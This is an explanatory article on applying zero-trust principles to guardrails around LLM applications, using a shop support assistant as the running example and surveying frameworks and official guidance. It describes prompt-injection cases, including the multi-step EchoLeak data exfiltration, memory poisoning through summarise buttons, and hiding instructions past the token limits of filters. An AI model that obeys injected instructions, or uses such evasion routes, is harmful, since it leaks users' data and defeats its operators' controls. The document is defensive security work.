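# Guardrails around language model inputs and outputs under zero trust

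## What zero trust and guardrails are

A guardrail is a component outside a language model that checks an input, an output or a proposed action and can allow, change or stop it. Zero trust is a computer security principle under which no person, device or program is trusted because of its location or a check it passed earlier. The system evaluates each request separately and grants only the access the task needs. Guardrails began mostly as filters against harmful or embarrassing text, and zero trust began as a response to break-ins on corporate networks. They now overlap because companies connect language models to their documents, databases and email, where text that manipulates the model's output can also do damage.

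### One call to a deployed model

A language model takes in text and writes a continuation. The rest of what a user sees as "the assistant" is ordinary software around the model, and guardrails are part of that software.

Suppose a customer tells a furniture shop's support assistant that a table arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The application sends the model more than this message. It puts the system instructions first, often called the system prompt, in which the developer directs the assistant to discuss only orders and follow the returns policy. It also searches the shop's documents for passages about damaged goods and includes them, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Finally, it includes descriptions of the available tools, such as an order lookup and a refund function.

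The model then produces either a response for the customer or a tool call, which is a structured request for other software to do something, such as refund €240 on the customer's order. The model cannot issue the refund itself. The application reads the tool call, runs it with whatever credentials it holds, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This loop can repeat many times before the customer sees an answer. The industry calls a system that runs the loop with some independence an agent.

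All of these pieces reach the model as one sequence of text. Markers separate the parts, and developers train models to give the system instructions more weight. But nothing in the mechanism prevents a sentence in a retrieved document from working as an instruction, and most attacks in this field depend on that.

A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to make a model give help it should refuse, for instance by presenting a dangerous request as a scene in a novel. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it into the conversation and indirect when it arrives in a document, web page or tool result. The distinction affects where checks should go, because in an indirect injection the user is usually the victim and has typed nothing suspicious. The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect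 LLMs from persistent threats* describes two indirect injections, one in which Google's Gemini leaked data after processing a manipulated calendar entry and another in which hidden HTML instructions in an email compromised ChatGPT's Deep Research.

In the shop's assistant, a guardrail could check the customer's message, the retrieved passages, the refund call or the final reply. It might be a list of forbidden patterns, a rule about refund amounts, or a guard model, which is a model trained to classify prompts or responses as allowed or not. A guardrail can also edit a message instead of blocking it, for example by blanking out a card number and letting the rest through.

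Two numbers describe how well such a check works. The detection rate is the share of harmful items that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Neither means much alone, since a guardrail that blocks everything has a detection rate of 100%. The base rate, which is the share of all items that are harmful, also matters. If 100 of 10,000 messages are attacks, a guardrail with a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2% flags 90 attacks and 198 of the 9,900 harmless messages, so more than two thirds of the messages it flags are harmless.

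### From the perimeter to zero trust

Companies used to secure their networks at the edge. A firewall stood between the internal network and the internet, and anyone who had logged in on the inside could reach a broad range of systems. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) explains that an attacker who gets past the edge can move from system to system unhindered. Remote staff, personal devices and cloud services made networks harder to defend because there was no longer a single edge. *The de-perimeterisation of information security* (Spencer and Pizio, 2023) adds that firewalls were becoming hard to maintain in the early 2000s as traffic grew in volume and variety.

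A group of corporate security chiefs had been discussing the problem since the summer of 2003. According to Howells, in *World without frontiers*, they founded the Jericho Forum in January 2004 at the Reading offices of The Open Group, an industry consortium. They called their remedy "deperimeterisation", a word that did not catch on outside the trade, but their principles have aged better. The first of the commandments that the Jericho Forum (2007) published is that protection should be specific to the asset at risk, and the third reads, in full, "Assume context at your peril." John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, named this line of thinking "zero trust" in 2010. In August 2020 the US standards agency NIST published Special Publication 800-207, by Rose and colleagues, which remains the usual reference for the vocabulary.

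### NIST's definition and components

Rose and colleagues define zero trust as a collection of concepts for reducing uncertainty when a system enforces "accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network that its owner regards as compromised. Under this definition, the defender assumes that an attacker is already inside and accepts that some uncertainty will remain.

The document lists seven tenets and states that an organisation may not manage all of them in pure form. Those most relevant to guardrails concern access, policy and monitoring. The system evaluates the requester before granting access to a resource for each session, and access to one resource does not carry over to another. It grants only the privileges the task requires, so permission to read a record does not include permission to delete it. Policy is dynamic and can be stricter for more sensitive data. A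 decision can depend on the requester's identity, the device's software version, the time, recent behaviour and reports of active attacks. The organisation also monitors all its assets, trusts none of them inherently, and uses data from traffic and access requests to improve the policy.

The definition applies to each request, but the tenet applies to each session and allows the evaluation to have happened "sometime recently". Relying on a recent evaluation is sensible when an employee opens a payroll application. It works badly in a conversation with a language model, where a harmless first message is poor evidence that the tenth message, or a document the application fetches in between, is safe.

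Rose and colleagues also limit their tenets to work inside an organisation or with its partners. They exclude anonymous public and consumer-facing processes because a company cannot impose its internal policies on strangers. The furniture shop, for example, cannot require its customers to patch their laptops, though it might apply some policies to registered customers. It does have full control over what its own assistant may access, and for a public chatbot the principle is most useful there.

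Zero trust divides access control between a decision point, which decides whether a request may pass, and an enforcement point, which lets it through or stops it. NIST divides the decision point into a policy engine, which makes and logs the decision, and a policy administrator, which carries it out by opening or closing the connection. When an employee tries to reach the human resources database from a laptop, a program on the laptop forwards the request to the administrator, and the engine evaluates it. If the engine approves it, the administrator sets up a channel between the laptop and the gateway in front of the database. The administrator can close that channel later if, say, the session times out or the employee fails to reauthenticate.

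One guardrail program often both decides whether a message is allowed and enforces that decision, so the two jobs are easy to confuse. A guard model that labels a message "unsafe" has made a decision, but that decision isn't enforced unless other code withholds the message.

Every enforcement point has an implicit trust zone behind it, where the system treats everything as already cleared. Rose and colleagues compare this zone to an airport's boarding area, where passengers mix with staff and aircrew near the gates, and everyone counts as trusted because everyone has passed the same security checkpoint.

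The most important rule for placing guardrails is therefore that a check cannot apply policy beyond its place in the flow of traffic. The airport checkpoint can do nothing about an object that a passenger picks up afterwards in the terminal. Similarly, a guardrail on the customer's message does not check the returns document that the application retrieves a moment later, and a guardrail on the final reply cannot stop a refund that has already gone out. NIST's remedy is to make the trust zone as small as possible by moving checks closer to the resource they protect. A classifier on incoming messages is no substitute for this, however high its detection rate.

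### Carrying the principle over to language models

NIST's term "subjects" covers people as well as applications and other non-human entities that request information, so an assistant that requests a customer's order history is a subject. Language model deployments add routes along which data and instructions can travel. Cloud Security Alliance's *Designing Prompt Injection Resilient LLMs* describes a deployment as an ecosystem of datasets, vector databases (the search indexes behind retrieval), prompt interfaces, agents and third-party services, which developers often combine in ways that open new paths for data to escape. The Alliance recommends starting from the things that need protection, which is also the Jericho Forum's first commandment.

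The most official version of the transfer came in August 2025 from two national cybersecurity agencies, Germany's BSI and France's ANSSI. BSI and ANSSI's *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2025) is voluntary guidance and prescribes no particular technology. It sets out six principles:

- authentication and authorisation
- input and output restrictions
- sandboxing, which means running a component in a closed environment
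- monitoring, reporting and controlling
- threat intelligence
- awareness

Guardrails implement the input and output restrictions directly. A guardrail in front of a tool call can also handle part of authorisation by enforcing rules about who may do what, and guardrail logs can be used for monitoring. Threat intelligence can help keep guardrails current as new attacks appear. Sandboxing is a different kind of control, and awareness is a matter for the people who build and use the system. A company that has only bought a guardrail product has therefore covered one of the six principles and parts of some others. The French agency's summary page, ANSSI's *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), instead emphasises limiting the system's access rights, making its decisions transparent and keeping critical decisions under human supervision.

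According to Privacy Daily's *French, German Watchdogs Issue Zero-Trust Guidance for LLM Design* (2025), the agencies hold that zero trust protects these applications only to a degree, and that "residual risks may remain" even with full adherence to its principles. They also warn operators against blindly trusting the outputs and automated actions of a system that indirect prompt injection may have compromised. In a later guide on evasion attacks, which include prompt injection, BSI acknowledges that there is "no single bullet proof solution", as quoted by The Decoder.

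### Which risks lead

The best-known ranking of security risks is the Top 10 for LLM Applications from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. OWASP published the third version in August 2026. An SC Media article produced in partnership with OWASP gives the order as follows.

| Rank | Risk | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend |
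| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The system exposes confidential data through an unauthorised channel |
| 3 | Excessive agency | The system has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs |
| 4 | Supply chain | Attackers tamper with third-party models, training data or adapters |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Corrupted data or models skew recommendations and decisions |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use runs up costs, disrupts the service or lets an attacker clone the model |
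| 7 | Misinformation | False output looks credible enough to influence a decision |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Outsiders obtain system instructions, tool descriptions or policy text |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the search layer let attackers poison results or extract data |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Other software acts on the model's output without checking it |

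OWASP's definition of prompt injection is wider than the one given above, since it includes legitimate users who accidentally make the model behave in unintended ways. Prompt injection's first place in OWASP's ranking rests mostly on practitioners' judgement. This edition was the first to use incident data, and *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 6,639 recorded incidents made up a quarter of the weighting, with practitioners' judgement making up the rest. On incidents alone, prompt injection would not have reached the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP attributes this to teams defending heavily against it, so that fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if practitioners overrated the risk.

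The evidence for excessive agency is firmer. This risk rose from sixth place to third, and Michael Bargury of Zenity, quoted in OWASP's announcement (OWASP, 2026), calls it the risk where expert judgement most clearly matches the incident record. Zenity sells protection for agents, so it has an interest in the finding. Improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth over the same period. Steve Wilson, who co-led the project and works for the security company Exabeam, reaches a conclusion close to NIST's. As Constantin summarises it, Wilson wants read-only tools, requests that run under the user's own limited identity, human approval for anything hard to reverse, and a policy enforcement point between the model and everything downstream.

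OWASP gives similar advice on prompt injection. Designers should assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instructions, Infosecurity Magazine reports, and should limit what the model may do and what its outputs may reach. Zero trust likewise assumes that the network is compromised. This assumption also rules out the common shortcut of relying solely on hidden context, such as the system instructions, to control authorisation. A €100 limit on the shop's refunds therefore has to be enforced in the refund software, not just by a line telling the assistant to refuse larger ones.

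### Deciding access and judging meaning

Zero trust transfers imperfectly from networks to language models in one respect, which affects everything a guardrail can guarantee. Classic zero trust uses identity and attributes to decide who may reach what. Rose and colleagues list the policy engine's inputs as the account and its privileges, the state of the device, the requirements of the resource, and feeds about known threats. Most of the questions in such a decision have a definite answer that the system can look up. The inputs can still mislead, since an attacker may steal a password or subvert the decision process itself, and some of the behavioural signals are statistical.

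Checking identity does not help much against an indirect injection. The customer is genuine, the assistant's credentials are valid, and the assistant is allowed to use the refund function, but the instruction came from an untrusted source. To catch it by inspection, a guardrail has to judge what the text means, such as whether "refund this order in full" in a forwarded email is an attack, a quotation or a customer's clumsy request. The guardrail can't look this up in a database. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025) notes that input and output filters often rely on heuristic, AI-based mechanisms.

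Some guardrails, such as a cap on refunds or a fixed list of permitted email recipients, don't interpret language. They work much like conventional access rules and give the same answer however an attacker words the request. A guard model's answer can change with the wording, which the attacker is free to choose and can often revise after a failed attempt. It is therefore debatable whether such a classifier counts as enforcement in the zero-trust sense, even where its measured error rates are low.

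## Drawing the trust boundaries of a deployment

A guardrail can only check data that reaches it, so placing one well requires a map of how data moves through the deployment. Security engineers call this work threat modelling and often start with a data flow diagram. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) lists the four elements of such a diagram: external entities (a customer, for example), processes, data stores, and the flows that connect them. A trust boundary is a place on the diagram where data passes between parties or components that deserve different degrees of trust.

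ANSSI's *Security Recommendations for a Generative AI System* (2024) covers much of the groundwork. It recommends mapping everything connected to the model, rating confidence in each outside data source, and documenting and approving every flow to other applications. Getting from that inventory to a set of checks takes six steps:

1. List every source of text that can reach the model and every destination that its output can reach.
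2. Draw the flows between them.
3. Mark who can write to each source.
4. Mark what damage each destination allows.
5. Put a check wherever trust falls or possible damage rises.
6. Confirm that no path goes round a check.

A team that already has a product and starts at step 5 will probably put the check where the product is easiest to install.

### The support assistant, step by step

The furniture shop's assistant can read customer messages, retrieve help pages and past emails from the support mailbox, look up orders and issue refunds of up to €100. Staff handle larger refunds.

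Those features give four obvious sources: messages, help pages, emails and order records. Four more are easy to miss: the system instructions, the tool descriptions, the refund function's replies, and the summary the assistant stores after each conversation for use in the next one. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) gives a test for completeness: indirect injection is possible wherever an attacker can control part of the model's input, including tool results, images and audio. The customer's photograph of the cracked table therefore belongs on the list, as part of the message.

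The model's output goes to the customer's screen, the order lookup, the refund function and the store of summaries. The screen needs some thought because a browser may contact other servers when it displays links and images in a reply.

Automatic tools can only partly help draw the flows. According to *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026), established programs for tracing data through code, such as CodeQL and Semgrep, treat the result of a model call as opaque and never mark it as a source. Their analysis therefore misses the path from a past email through the model to the refund function. Someone has to draw that path by hand, and it is safest to assume that every source can influence every destination, which gives 32 paths for eight sources and four destinations.

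Marking who can write to each source is the step most likely to change the map. Anyone who knows the support address can add to the shop's past emails, even though they sit in its own database behind a login. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, counts a company's private document stores among the components that the whole system's security rests on, and treats emails as hostile. A searchable support mailbox is both a private store and a collection of emails. Its trust level should depend on who can write to it, since an attacker needs only to get text into the store. In order records, the shop's software writes the price and date, and the customer writes the delivery note. A mixed source like this takes the level of its least trusted writer unless the application can separate the fields.

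One way to assess the damage is to suppose that an attacker chooses the model's output and ask what each destination would do with it. The refund function would pay out €100, repeatedly if nothing counts the refunds. The order lookup only reads data, but it brings private data into the context, and a reply can then disclose it.

Checks belong where text from a less trusted writer enters a component that acts for someone more trusted. They also belong where output can do more damage because it reaches a component that can disclose information, spend money or store data. *From Models to Services* (2026) identifies five trust boundaries in a hosted model service. One of them runs inside the context and separates the developer's instructions, the user's message and outside data. Current models have no enforcement point there, so the checks for that boundary have to run before the text enters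 the context or after the model produces its output.

Checks on incoming text are mostly probabilistic, because deterministic detection of indirect injection is still an open research problem, according to Microsoft. They make an attack less likely to succeed but don't rule it out. A check at a destination can often be a fixed rule, like the cap on refunds, and the firmest rules belong in front of the destinations where an attack could do the most damage.

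The shop's map then looks like this:

| Flow | Trust level of the source | Possible damage | Required check |
|---|---|---|---|
| System instructions and tool descriptions to model | High: the shop's developers | Alters every conversation | Review of every change |
| Customer message to model | Low: anyone using the chat | Steers the reply and tool calls | Input check; the application attaches the customer's identity |
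| Help pages to model | Fairly high: staff who publish them | Wrong advice to many customers | Approval before publication |
| Past emails to model | Low: anyone who knows the address | Steers another person's conversation | Retrieval of this customer's emails only; check on the text |
| Order records and refund results to model | Mixed: shop software and customers | Same as for emails | Needed fields only; free text counts as low |
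| Stored summaries to model | Low: output of earlier conversations | Steers a later conversation | Same check as for emails, on every read |
| Model to order lookup | Low | Exposes another customer's order | Lookup runs under the customer's identity |
| Model to refund function | Low | Loses money | Refund software checks the owner, the limit and earlier refunds |
| Model to customer's screen | Low | Leaks data, makes false promises, shows harmful links | Response check; no images or links from outside sites |
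| Model to summary store | Low | Keeps an attack alive | Fixed format; record of the sources |

Some of these checks are work for a guardrail product, and others are a few lines in the shop's own software.

The last step is to trace back from each destination and look for routes that the table does not cover. An older staff tool might call the refund software through an interface that has no limit. A nightly job might summarise emails with the same model but skip the check on retrieved text.

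Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about prompt injection, suggests a quick way to find the worst paths, which is to look for any system that combines private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. The shop's assistant has all three. The attacker may be the customer, who can read other people's data in the assistant's reply, so blocking outside links wouldn't prevent the leak. The shop can prevent it by retrieving only the customer's own emails and orders, so that other people's data never enters the context.

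### Why the model's own output is untrusted

Although the shop chose the model and wrote its instructions, the table lists all of the model's output as low trust because nobody can tell from the outside which part of the context produced a given output. *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles*, from the security consultancy NCC Group, concludes that the functions available to a model should change with the data it has read. An assistant that has read only the shop's help pages could keep its refund function. It should lose that function once it has read a stranger's email, because any refund it then requests may come from instructions in the email.

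The cautious rule comes from information-flow control, a field that attaches labels to data and follows them through a program. The output takes the labels of all the inputs, so it is as untrusted as the least trusted text in the context. *Sightline* (2026) notes that this rule never misses a flow but also gives the output labels from data it never used, which is called label creep. In the shop's case, the customer's first message is untrusted, so every later output is too, and the label no longer distinguishes between outputs. Researchers are trying to narrow the labels by examining the model's internal computation, but *Sightline* says it is unclear what evidence about that computation could set a limit at all.

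A designer has two practical ways to handle output with a low trust label. One is to keep the label and check the output at each destination. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends checking an output's type, format and permitted range, and repeating the authorisation check before any action. Such a check raises trust for one purpose only. For example, a refund request for €80 may be well formed and within the limit even if the customer isn't owed anything. The other way is to split the work. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* recommends isolating untrusted content and processing it in a quarantined model call. The shop could have one call read the email and return only an order number and one of five complaint categories. An attacker could still influence the category, but could not pass a sentence of instructions to the call that has the refund function.

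Summaries and memory follow the same rule, because they are model output that the application keeps. An email's sender still influences a summary of it, but that influence is hidden because the next conversation receives the summary in the assistant's own style with no sender attached. Microsoft's security blog reported in 2026 that companies had exploited this by putting hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons to make assistants remember those companies as trusted sources. Microsoft counted more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries.

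A stored summary should therefore keep the label of its least trusted source, and the application should check the summary again every time it loads it. The application should get important facts from other sources, such as payment records to confirm whether a customer has already had a refund, regardless of what the summary contains.

### Failures between stages

In *Unvalidated Trust*, Schwarz (2025) examines more broadly what happens when one stage of a system accepts another's output without an independent check. Schwarz groups 41 risk patterns into seven classes by the mechanism that makes each possible: disguised text, transfers between media such as images and text, structure that a model reads as instruction, session state and memory, connections between components, social framing, and agents that act on the world.

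Between August 20 and September 10, 2025, Schwarz sent text prompts to three commercial models (DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) and a small local model, Phi-3-mini. Each experiment ran 50 or 100 times per model, with default settings and a new session each time. The scores recorded whether a model recovered a concealed meaning, whether it then produced something a person could act on, and whether it refused.

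The three commercial models were asked to convert an unreadable version of a harmless sentence into readable text and do nothing else. Under one framing of the task, they did more than that in 8%, 24% and 35% of trials, depending on the model, compared with none of 300 trials under another framing. A filter that ran before the conversion would have checked only the unreadable version. Schwarz advises treating converted text as new, untrusted input, and the same reasoning applies to translations and transcripts.

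The evidence is weaker on the study's main theme. Schwarz tested 32 of the 41 patterns and argued for the other nine on conceptual grounds. Those nine include unverified trust between modules, planted cache content and the reprogramming of an agent's policy. No experiment used tools or a live chain of components. Where a pattern needed an image reader, Schwarz typed in the text it would have passed on. The paper also describes its scoring inconsistently. In one passage two reviewers label at least a fifth of the trials, while in another the scoring is programmatic, with no measure of agreement. The models are now old, and Schwarz did not test the recommended defences. The patterns make a good checklist for reviewing a map of trust boundaries but a poor guide to how often such failures happen in real deployments.

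### EchoLeak

A documented failure across several boundaries comes from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their email and files. The security company Aim Security found that an outsider could extract internal data by sending one email, and that the employee did not have to click anything. The flaw, EchoLeak, has the official identifier CVE-2025-32711. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the chain from public reports. The data crossed five boundaries:

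1. Outside sender to mailbox. Reddy and Gujral assume that ordinary email filters let the message through, since it carried no malware.
2. Mailbox to the model's context. Microsoft had a classifier for prompt injection here, and the email passed it.
3. Outsider's text to internal files. No check separated the two, and Copilot could combine the email with anything the employee had permission to read.
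4. Model to displayed answer. A filter for external links was in place and missed this one.
5. Employee's screen to the internet. The application loaded outside content automatically. A list of approved domains should have blocked the request, but an approved Microsoft service relayed it.

Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both disclosed it in June. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

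Copilot had three checks that the email had to pass, each with a gap, but no check separated outside text from internal files. Reddy and Gujral argue that the attack "fails by design" if the assistant never uses email from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. However, their table of defences marks that measure as failing against the final leak, and strict limits on outgoing requests as succeeding. They ran no experiments, so the table can't settle which fix matters more, and a cautious designer would use both.

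### Signs of a badly drawn map

Some faults are visible on the diagram before anyone tests the system.

- The only check is at the front door. In the shop's case it would cover customer messages and leave the other nine flows open.
- The map treats tool results as internal data. The order lookup is the shop's own software, but it returns delivery notes that customers wrote.
- Trust rises along a path and nobody can name the check that raised it. This often happens where a component stores text and another reads it later.
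- A large box has no flows drawn inside it. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) models a healthcare assistant with eight trust boundaries and assumes that flows within each zone are secure. That keeps the analysis manageable, but under zero trust every such box is an implicit trust zone and needs a diagram of its own.
- The system settles permissions once, at start-up. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five other agencies describe a hypothetical support-ticket agent that keeps relying on stored authorisations after an attacker takes over its scheduling component. The attacker then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds.
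- The map stops at the edge of the company's own network. In the ChatGPT Deep Research case, the request that carried the data out came from the provider's servers, so, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out, the company's own monitoring might never have recorded it.

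## Choosing a guardrail framework and where it runs

The map of the furniture shop's assistant has ten flows, and most of them need a check. A guardrail framework is software that runs several guardrails in a set order and acts on their verdicts. Some frameworks can run in more than one place. The location matters more than the choice of framework, because it determines which text a check receives and whether it receives any information about the user.

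### Five places to run a check

A check has access to the most information when it runs inside the application. A guardrail library is code that the application calls at points its developers choose, so it can receive anything the application holds, including the customer's verified identity, each retrieved email before it joins the prompt, the whole conversation, and the refund call with its amount and order number, all in plaintext. The developers who build the assistant also run the check. However, the library doesn't check traffic where they haven't added a call to it. Ben, in *LLM Guard Is Archived*, names new endpoints, background jobs and autonomous agents as typical gaps, and the shop's nightly job that summarises emails could easily be one. The point is sound, although Ben writes for Grepture, which sells a gateway.

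A gateway is a server that model traffic passes through on its way to the provider. Developers point the application at the gateway's address, and a central platform or security team usually operates the gateway. The application's encrypted connection ends there, so the gateway has the full prompt and response in plaintext. But it has less context than a library, because retrieved emails arrive already mixed into the prompt, and every request may come from the same service account unless the application forwards the customer's identity. The refund request goes from the application to the refund software, so it never passes through a model gateway.

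Ben argues that the gateway has scanned any traffic that leaves, but this holds only if traffic can't leave another way. A developer with a private API key and an open internet connection can call the provider directly, so the company has to keep provider keys in the gateway and block direct connections. The gateway's policy can also leave gaps. Redpanda, which makes an AI gateway, notes that a guardrail with input-only policies does not evaluate responses. Other products filter traffic before it reaches the application. Cloudflare's *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI* describes a filter at the network's edge that stops unsafe prompts before they reach a company's infrastructure. In the shop's case, that filter would receive the customer's message but not the emails the application adds afterwards.

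A separate cloud service returns a verdict based only on what the caller sends it, which may or may not include the user's identity or the earlier conversation. The vendor runs the service, so the text leaves the company. Traffic goes unguarded wherever the call is missing, as with a library, or the caller ignores the verdict. For instance, the interface that AWS's *Concepts* describes returns scores and never blocks, masks or rewrites anything. In zero-trust terms, it is part of a decision point, and the customer has to supply the enforcement point. A gateway can serve as the enforcement point. For example, agentgateway sends text to Amazon's service and then either rejects flagged content or, in audit mode, records the verdict and forwards the content unchanged.

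The company that hosts the model can also run the check as part of the model call. It has the whole prompt and response in plaintext, and the shop only has to configure the check. But the host does not know who the shop's customer is. Microsoft Purview requires a token that identifies the user before it can apply data security policies to that user's interactions.

A guardrail also may not check all the text it can access. By default, Microsoft runs several of its filters on the latest user message, so they may not check a retrieved email elsewhere in the prompt. Amazon's filters skip the model's reasoning text, according to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. A host's check covers only calls to that host, so an application that switches providers during an outage loses the check unless the new provider has an equivalent.

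The last place a guardrail can run is inside the model. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and a probe is a small classifier trained on them. The simplest kind takes the activations *h* at one layer and flags the text if *w · h + b* exceeds a threshold, where the weights *w* and the constant *b* are learned. The probe can draw on everything in the model's context, but it can't use information about the user that isn't there. Only whoever runs the model can install a probe, which means the provider or a company that hosts a model with downloadable weights. The probe needs retraining when the model changes, and it doesn't cover traffic to other models.

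### How the main frameworks work

NeMo Guardrails is an open-source framework from the chipmaker NVIDIA that runs as a library or as a server. It calls its checks "rails". NVIDIA's *Guardrails Sequence Diagrams* sets out five stages:

1. Input rails allow, alter or reject the user's message.
2. If NeMo searches a knowledge base, retrieval rails filter or transform the passages before they enter the prompt.
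3. Dialogue rails steer the conversation along flows that developers write in Colang, NeMo's own language.
4. Execution rails control which custom actions may run, and check their inputs and results.
5. Output rails allow, alter or reject the response.

Input and output rails are the most common, according to NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*. It lists execution rails as the only type that serves "agentic security", so a deployment with only input and output rails leaves an agent's actions unchecked. According to NVIDIA's *Engine Feature Support*, execution rails govern Python actions that NeMo runs. Separate tool rails validate the calls that the model proposes for the application to run, so the shop's refund function needs tool rails.

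NVIDIA still maintains NeMo, which matters for a security tool, and version 0.24.1 was current in November 2026. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, before the 0.24 series the server's checking endpoint could return a pass when the requested rails could not run, and NeMo could treat an unreadable answer from a content-safety model as a successful check. The 0.24 series reports both as errors.

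Guardrails AI, a company and a Python library of the same name, builds everything from validators. A validator tests text for one property, such as the presence of personal data, and the developer gives it an action for failures. When a validator fails, the library logs the failure and then takes that action. Guardrails AI offers these:

- "reask" sends the model a new prompt, built from the validators, up to a set number of times
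- "fix" substitutes the validator's corrected text
- "filter" drops the failing field from structured data
- "refrain" returns nothing
- "exception" raises an error for the application to handle
- "noop" returns the text unchanged

By default, Guardrails AI takes no action when a validator fails, a setting it calls "noop". In one of its examples, the validator for personal data fails a sentence containing a name and an email address, and the library returns the sentence unchanged. A developer who installs the validator without changing the default therefore gets a log entry, but the personal data still passes through. For complex applications, Guardrails AI recommends raising exceptions so that the application can handle each kind of failure differently. In *LLM Guard*, a review updated in October 2026, Cankurt counts the library among the maintained options.

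LLM Guard, from the security company Protect AI, passes text through a chain of scanners, up to 15 for prompts and 20 for responses. Each scanner returns a verdict and a risk score, and some also change the text. In Cankurt's example, a customer types a name and a card number. The first scanner replaces them with placeholders and stores the originals in a "vault", and further scanners test the prompt for toxicity and injection. The application stops if any scanner fails the prompt. Otherwise, the model answers without receiving the card number, and an output scanner restores the real values where appropriate.

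The package is well designed, but nobody maintains it any more. Its last release was in May 2025, and according to Ben, the repository became read-only on July 9, 2026. The package still installs, so a team following an old tutorial may not notice that it has been abandoned. New deployments should avoid it, and teams already using it need to set a date for replacing it.

Meta's LlamaFirewall assigns scanners by the source of a message, with separate roles for the user, the system, tools, the assistant and memory. This suits zero trust because a tool result gets its own checks instead of inheriting the user's. Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* gives the example of a travel agent that reads a poisoned review site. PromptGuard, a small classifier, scans the page for jailbreak phrasing, and the framework drops the page if it finds any. If PromptGuard misses the attack,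 a second scanner called AlignmentCheck should detect that the agent has switched from planning a trip to summarising the user's chat history, and halt it before it sends any data out. The example illustrates the design and is not a test result.

According to Meta's *How to use LlamaFirewall*, the AlignmentCheck scanner requires a key for Together, an outside model-hosting company. A team that chose the framework to keep conversations in-house should therefore leave that scanner off. LlamaFirewall also looks dormant. Its page on the piwheels package index, *llamafirewall*, listed no release newer than May 29, 2025 when the page was updated a year later. A team should look for a newer release before adopting the framework.

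The three big cloud companies sell similar checks as services. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, when the service runs as part of a model call, it first evaluates the input against all configured policies in parallel. If any policy blocks the input, the user gets a preset message and the service discards the model call. Otherwise the model responds, and the service evaluates the response and returns it unchanged, masks parts of it or replaces it. AWS updates the underlying detection models automatically. This keeps the checks current, but their behaviour can change even when the customer has changed nothing, and AWS advises customers to keep testing.

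Each control in Microsoft's guardrails combines a risk, a point at which to scan for it and a response. The four available scan points are the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. The two tool points are in preview and work only for agents built in Microsoft's own agent service. Azure Prompt Shields detects attacks, which Microsoft divides into those typed by users and instructions hidden in documents. An optional feature called spotlighting re-encodes documents so that the model treats them as less trustworthy, but the re-encoding makes them longer and more expensive to process. Spotlighting isn't available for agents, even though they are especially exposed to hostile documents.

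Templates in Google's Model Armor are reusable sets of filters with confidence levels, and floor settings define a minimum for a whole project or organisation. In 2025, Google Cloud described Model Armor's general interface as a detector that works with any model on any cloud, and offered blocking inside the model call for Gemini on its own platform.

Buyers tend to overlook limits on text length. PromptGuard reads 512 tokens at a time, a few hundred words, and Meta recommends splitting longer prompts into segments. In mid-2025 Model Armor's injection filter handled up to 2,000 tokens, and Google Cloud warned that longer text reduces accuracy without returning an error. An attacker can put an instruction at the end of a long email, where the filter may miss it.

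### A refund request in NeMo Guardrails

The shop could configure NeMo roughly as follows. The sketch leaves out the addresses of the guard models and their prompts.

```yaml
rails:
  input:
    flows:
      - jailbreak detection model
      - content safety check input $model=content_safety
      - topic safety check input $model=topic_control
  tool_output:
    flows:
      - tool call validation
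  tool_input:
    flows:
      - tool result validation
  output:
    flows:
      - content safety check output $model=content_safety
```

The tool rails are named from the model's point of view, so "tool output" means a call the model sends to a tool. Suppose a customer writes that a table arrived cracked and asks for €80 back.

1. The application confirms who the customer is and retrieves that customer's order and past emails.
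2. It submits the emails for checking before they enter the prompt. NeMo's retrieval rails would not cover them, because the shop runs its own search. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes an endpoint that checks text without calling the model, and recommends it for retrieved passages and tool data.
3. The input rails check the customer's message. If one of them blocks it, the main model's answer never reaches the customer.
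4. The model proposes an €80 refund. The tool rail validates the call, and NeMo hands it back to the application without running it.
5. The refund software confirms that the order belongs to this customer, that €80 is under the €100 limit and that nobody has refunded it already. Then it pays.
6. The result returns to the model through the other tool rail.
7. The model writes a confirmation, the output rail checks it, and the customer receives it.

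If the customer had planted an instruction to refund the order again in an old email, and it got past step 2, the content-safety rail in step 7 would not flag the polite confirmation. Step 5 would stop the second payment, and it is ordinary code outside the framework.

### What to do when a check flags something

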